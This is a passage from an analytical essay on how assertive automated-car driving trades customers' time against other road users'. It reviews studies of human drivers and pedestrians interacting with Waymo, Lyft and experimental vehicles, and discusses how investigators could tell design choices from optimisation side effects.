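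Making the driver responsible may discourage speeding, but much of what makes a driving style aggressive is legal. A car can change lanes ten times in a few miles and make someone slow down each time without breaking a rule. The customer saves time by delaying the people behind, who did not choose this. In the merging example, which uses invented numbers, a setting that lowered the courtesy weight from 1.5 to 1 would make the car cut in instead of merging behind. Tesla's styles may not contain such a weight, but they offer customers a similar trade-off between their own time and other drivers' time.

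The result is hard to call unintended, because Tesla described the lane changes in advance and the customer asked for them. But neither had to specify how much braking by other drivers would be too much.

### How people treat automated cars

Waymo argues for assertive driving on the assumption that people take advantage of passive cars. Drivers in laboratory experiments learned to do so, and recordings from real roads give the assumption some support.

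*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* used 25,906 nine-second recordings made by Waymo cars in American traffic. The researchers compared how closely human drivers cut in front of the Waymo and in front of other human drivers nearby:

| | In front of a Waymo | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
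| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed advantage of the car cutting in | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

The researchers suggest that some drivers exploit the Waymo, while others trust it to brake smoothly. The last row suggests a more mundane explanation. Someone who pulls in while going faster than the car behind is already moving away from it, so a short gap is less risky. The difference in gaps remained when the researchers compared cars cut off at similar speeds (7.51 metres against 9.25), but this comparison did not equalise how much faster the car pulling in was going. They also warn that Waymos keep a larger distance from the car in front, which may make short gaps possible. Drivers were also less likely to leave a Waymo under 5 metres, which would be unexpected if they felt free to do anything to it.

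The dataset dates from 2021 or earlier, so these drivers encountered Waymo's cars when they drove less assertively. Repeating the comparison with recordings from 2026 would show whether assertive driving has led other drivers to give the cars more room.

In the field test mentioned earlier, *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (2022), 18 participants drove their own cars in the Netherlands and encountered a supposedly automated car that a person secretly drove. They accepted smaller gaps in front of it and left less space after overtaking it than they did with an ordinary car. This comparison was better controlled than the one from Waymo's recordings, but the sample was small and the drivers knew they were in a study.

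People also seem to follow automated cars more closely. In *Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on the Car-Following Behaviour of Human Drivers*, Zhang, Masoud and Masoud used more than 1,000 hours of recordings by Lyft's automated cars, along with older recordings of ordinary traffic. They found that people drove fewer seconds behind an automated car than behind other cars, and that this gap varied less.

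In *Beyond behavioural change*, Jiao, Li and colleagues (2024) also used Lyft data and tested three other explanations for such results, finding that all three contributed: the recordings captured different traffic conditions, automated cars vary their driving less, and they drive differently in other ways. A person can follow a steady car more closely without thinking about who is driving it, so part of the effect would probably also appear behind a very smooth human driver.

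The evidence on pedestrians is weaker. *Wait or cross?* (2026) describes an Australian survey in which 493 people reported a stronger intention to cross in risky situations in front of automated cars than in front of human drivers. But people may not act at the kerb as they answered in a questionnaire. *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2020) reviews three earlier experiments with staged driverless cars. In one, pedestrians felt less comfortable crossing in front of the driverless car, and in the other two they crossed much as usual.

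In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) try to stop pedestrians from pushing in front of a car by having it usually yield but always keep a small chance of not yielding. They tested this on 27 people, who each crossed in front of a real vehicle 20 times. The vehicle's planner treated a collision as being as bad as losing 100 seconds. The pedestrians behaved as if it were as bad as losing only 3, understandably, because the vehicle moved at 0.2 metres per second and a passenger could stop it at any moment. Three people made the passenger stop it, and later said they had been testing the passenger on purpose.

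Pedestrians won 57 per cent of the conflicts, but this figure is a poor guide to who would win on a street, because the researchers moved the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to keep the contest close. They also had no human-driven vehicle for comparison. The experiment shows that such a planner can run on a real vehicle and that people yield more as they get closer to it. It does not show that a car that drives politely needs to start threatening pedestrians.

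### Design choice or side effect

Companies do not publish their full objectives, so an outsider who films a strange manoeuvre can rarely tell why it happened. The Waymo that set off alongside its neighbour at the four-way stop is an example. Engineers may have written a rule that allows this when another car already blocks the crossing traffic. The software may have copied human drivers, who do it too. Or the planner may have predicted that the crossing drivers would wait anyway and calculated a better score for going immediately. All three would look the same on video, but only the last would be an unforeseen result of optimisation.

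*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Texas officials documented at least 19 occasions on which Waymos illegally passed stopped school buses, and that the company then recalled its software. The cause is again uncertain. The cars may have failed to recognise that they had to stop, which would be a failure of perception. They may also have treated the bus as an obstruction to go round, like the delivery truck in Ludwick's example, which would be a bad trade-off and need a different repair.

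The most useful evidence would be the planner's own records of the alternatives it considered for each manoeuvre, their scores and the reactions it predicted. An investigator could then rerun the scene with everyone else's predicted movements held fixed. If the car now waited instead of setting off, its plan had relied on influencing other people to make way; otherwise it had not. For software that does not score separate plans, investigators would have to run many altered versions of the scene and compare what the car did.

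This test can reveal influence but not whether anyone intended it. To determine that, an investigator would need the engineers' written requirements and their pre-release tests. Tesla's seven conditions show how much written requirements can establish about intent. A company that released software after its tests had produced the manoeuvre could hardly call the behaviour unforeseen.

The effect on other people is easier to measure, at least for the company. Waymo's published recordings track surrounding vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians ten times a second. If Waymo gave an update to half of its cars first, it could compare how often people braked hard or stopped walking near each half. The public has much less data. The Frisc notes that many close calls with robotaxis go unrecorded, and Arizona legislators failed to pass a bill that would have made companies report near misses. California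 now lets police cite the operators of automated vehicles, but only for an offence. A driver who brakes early when a robotaxi merges legally would not appear in the crash figures, the citations or even a register of near misses.
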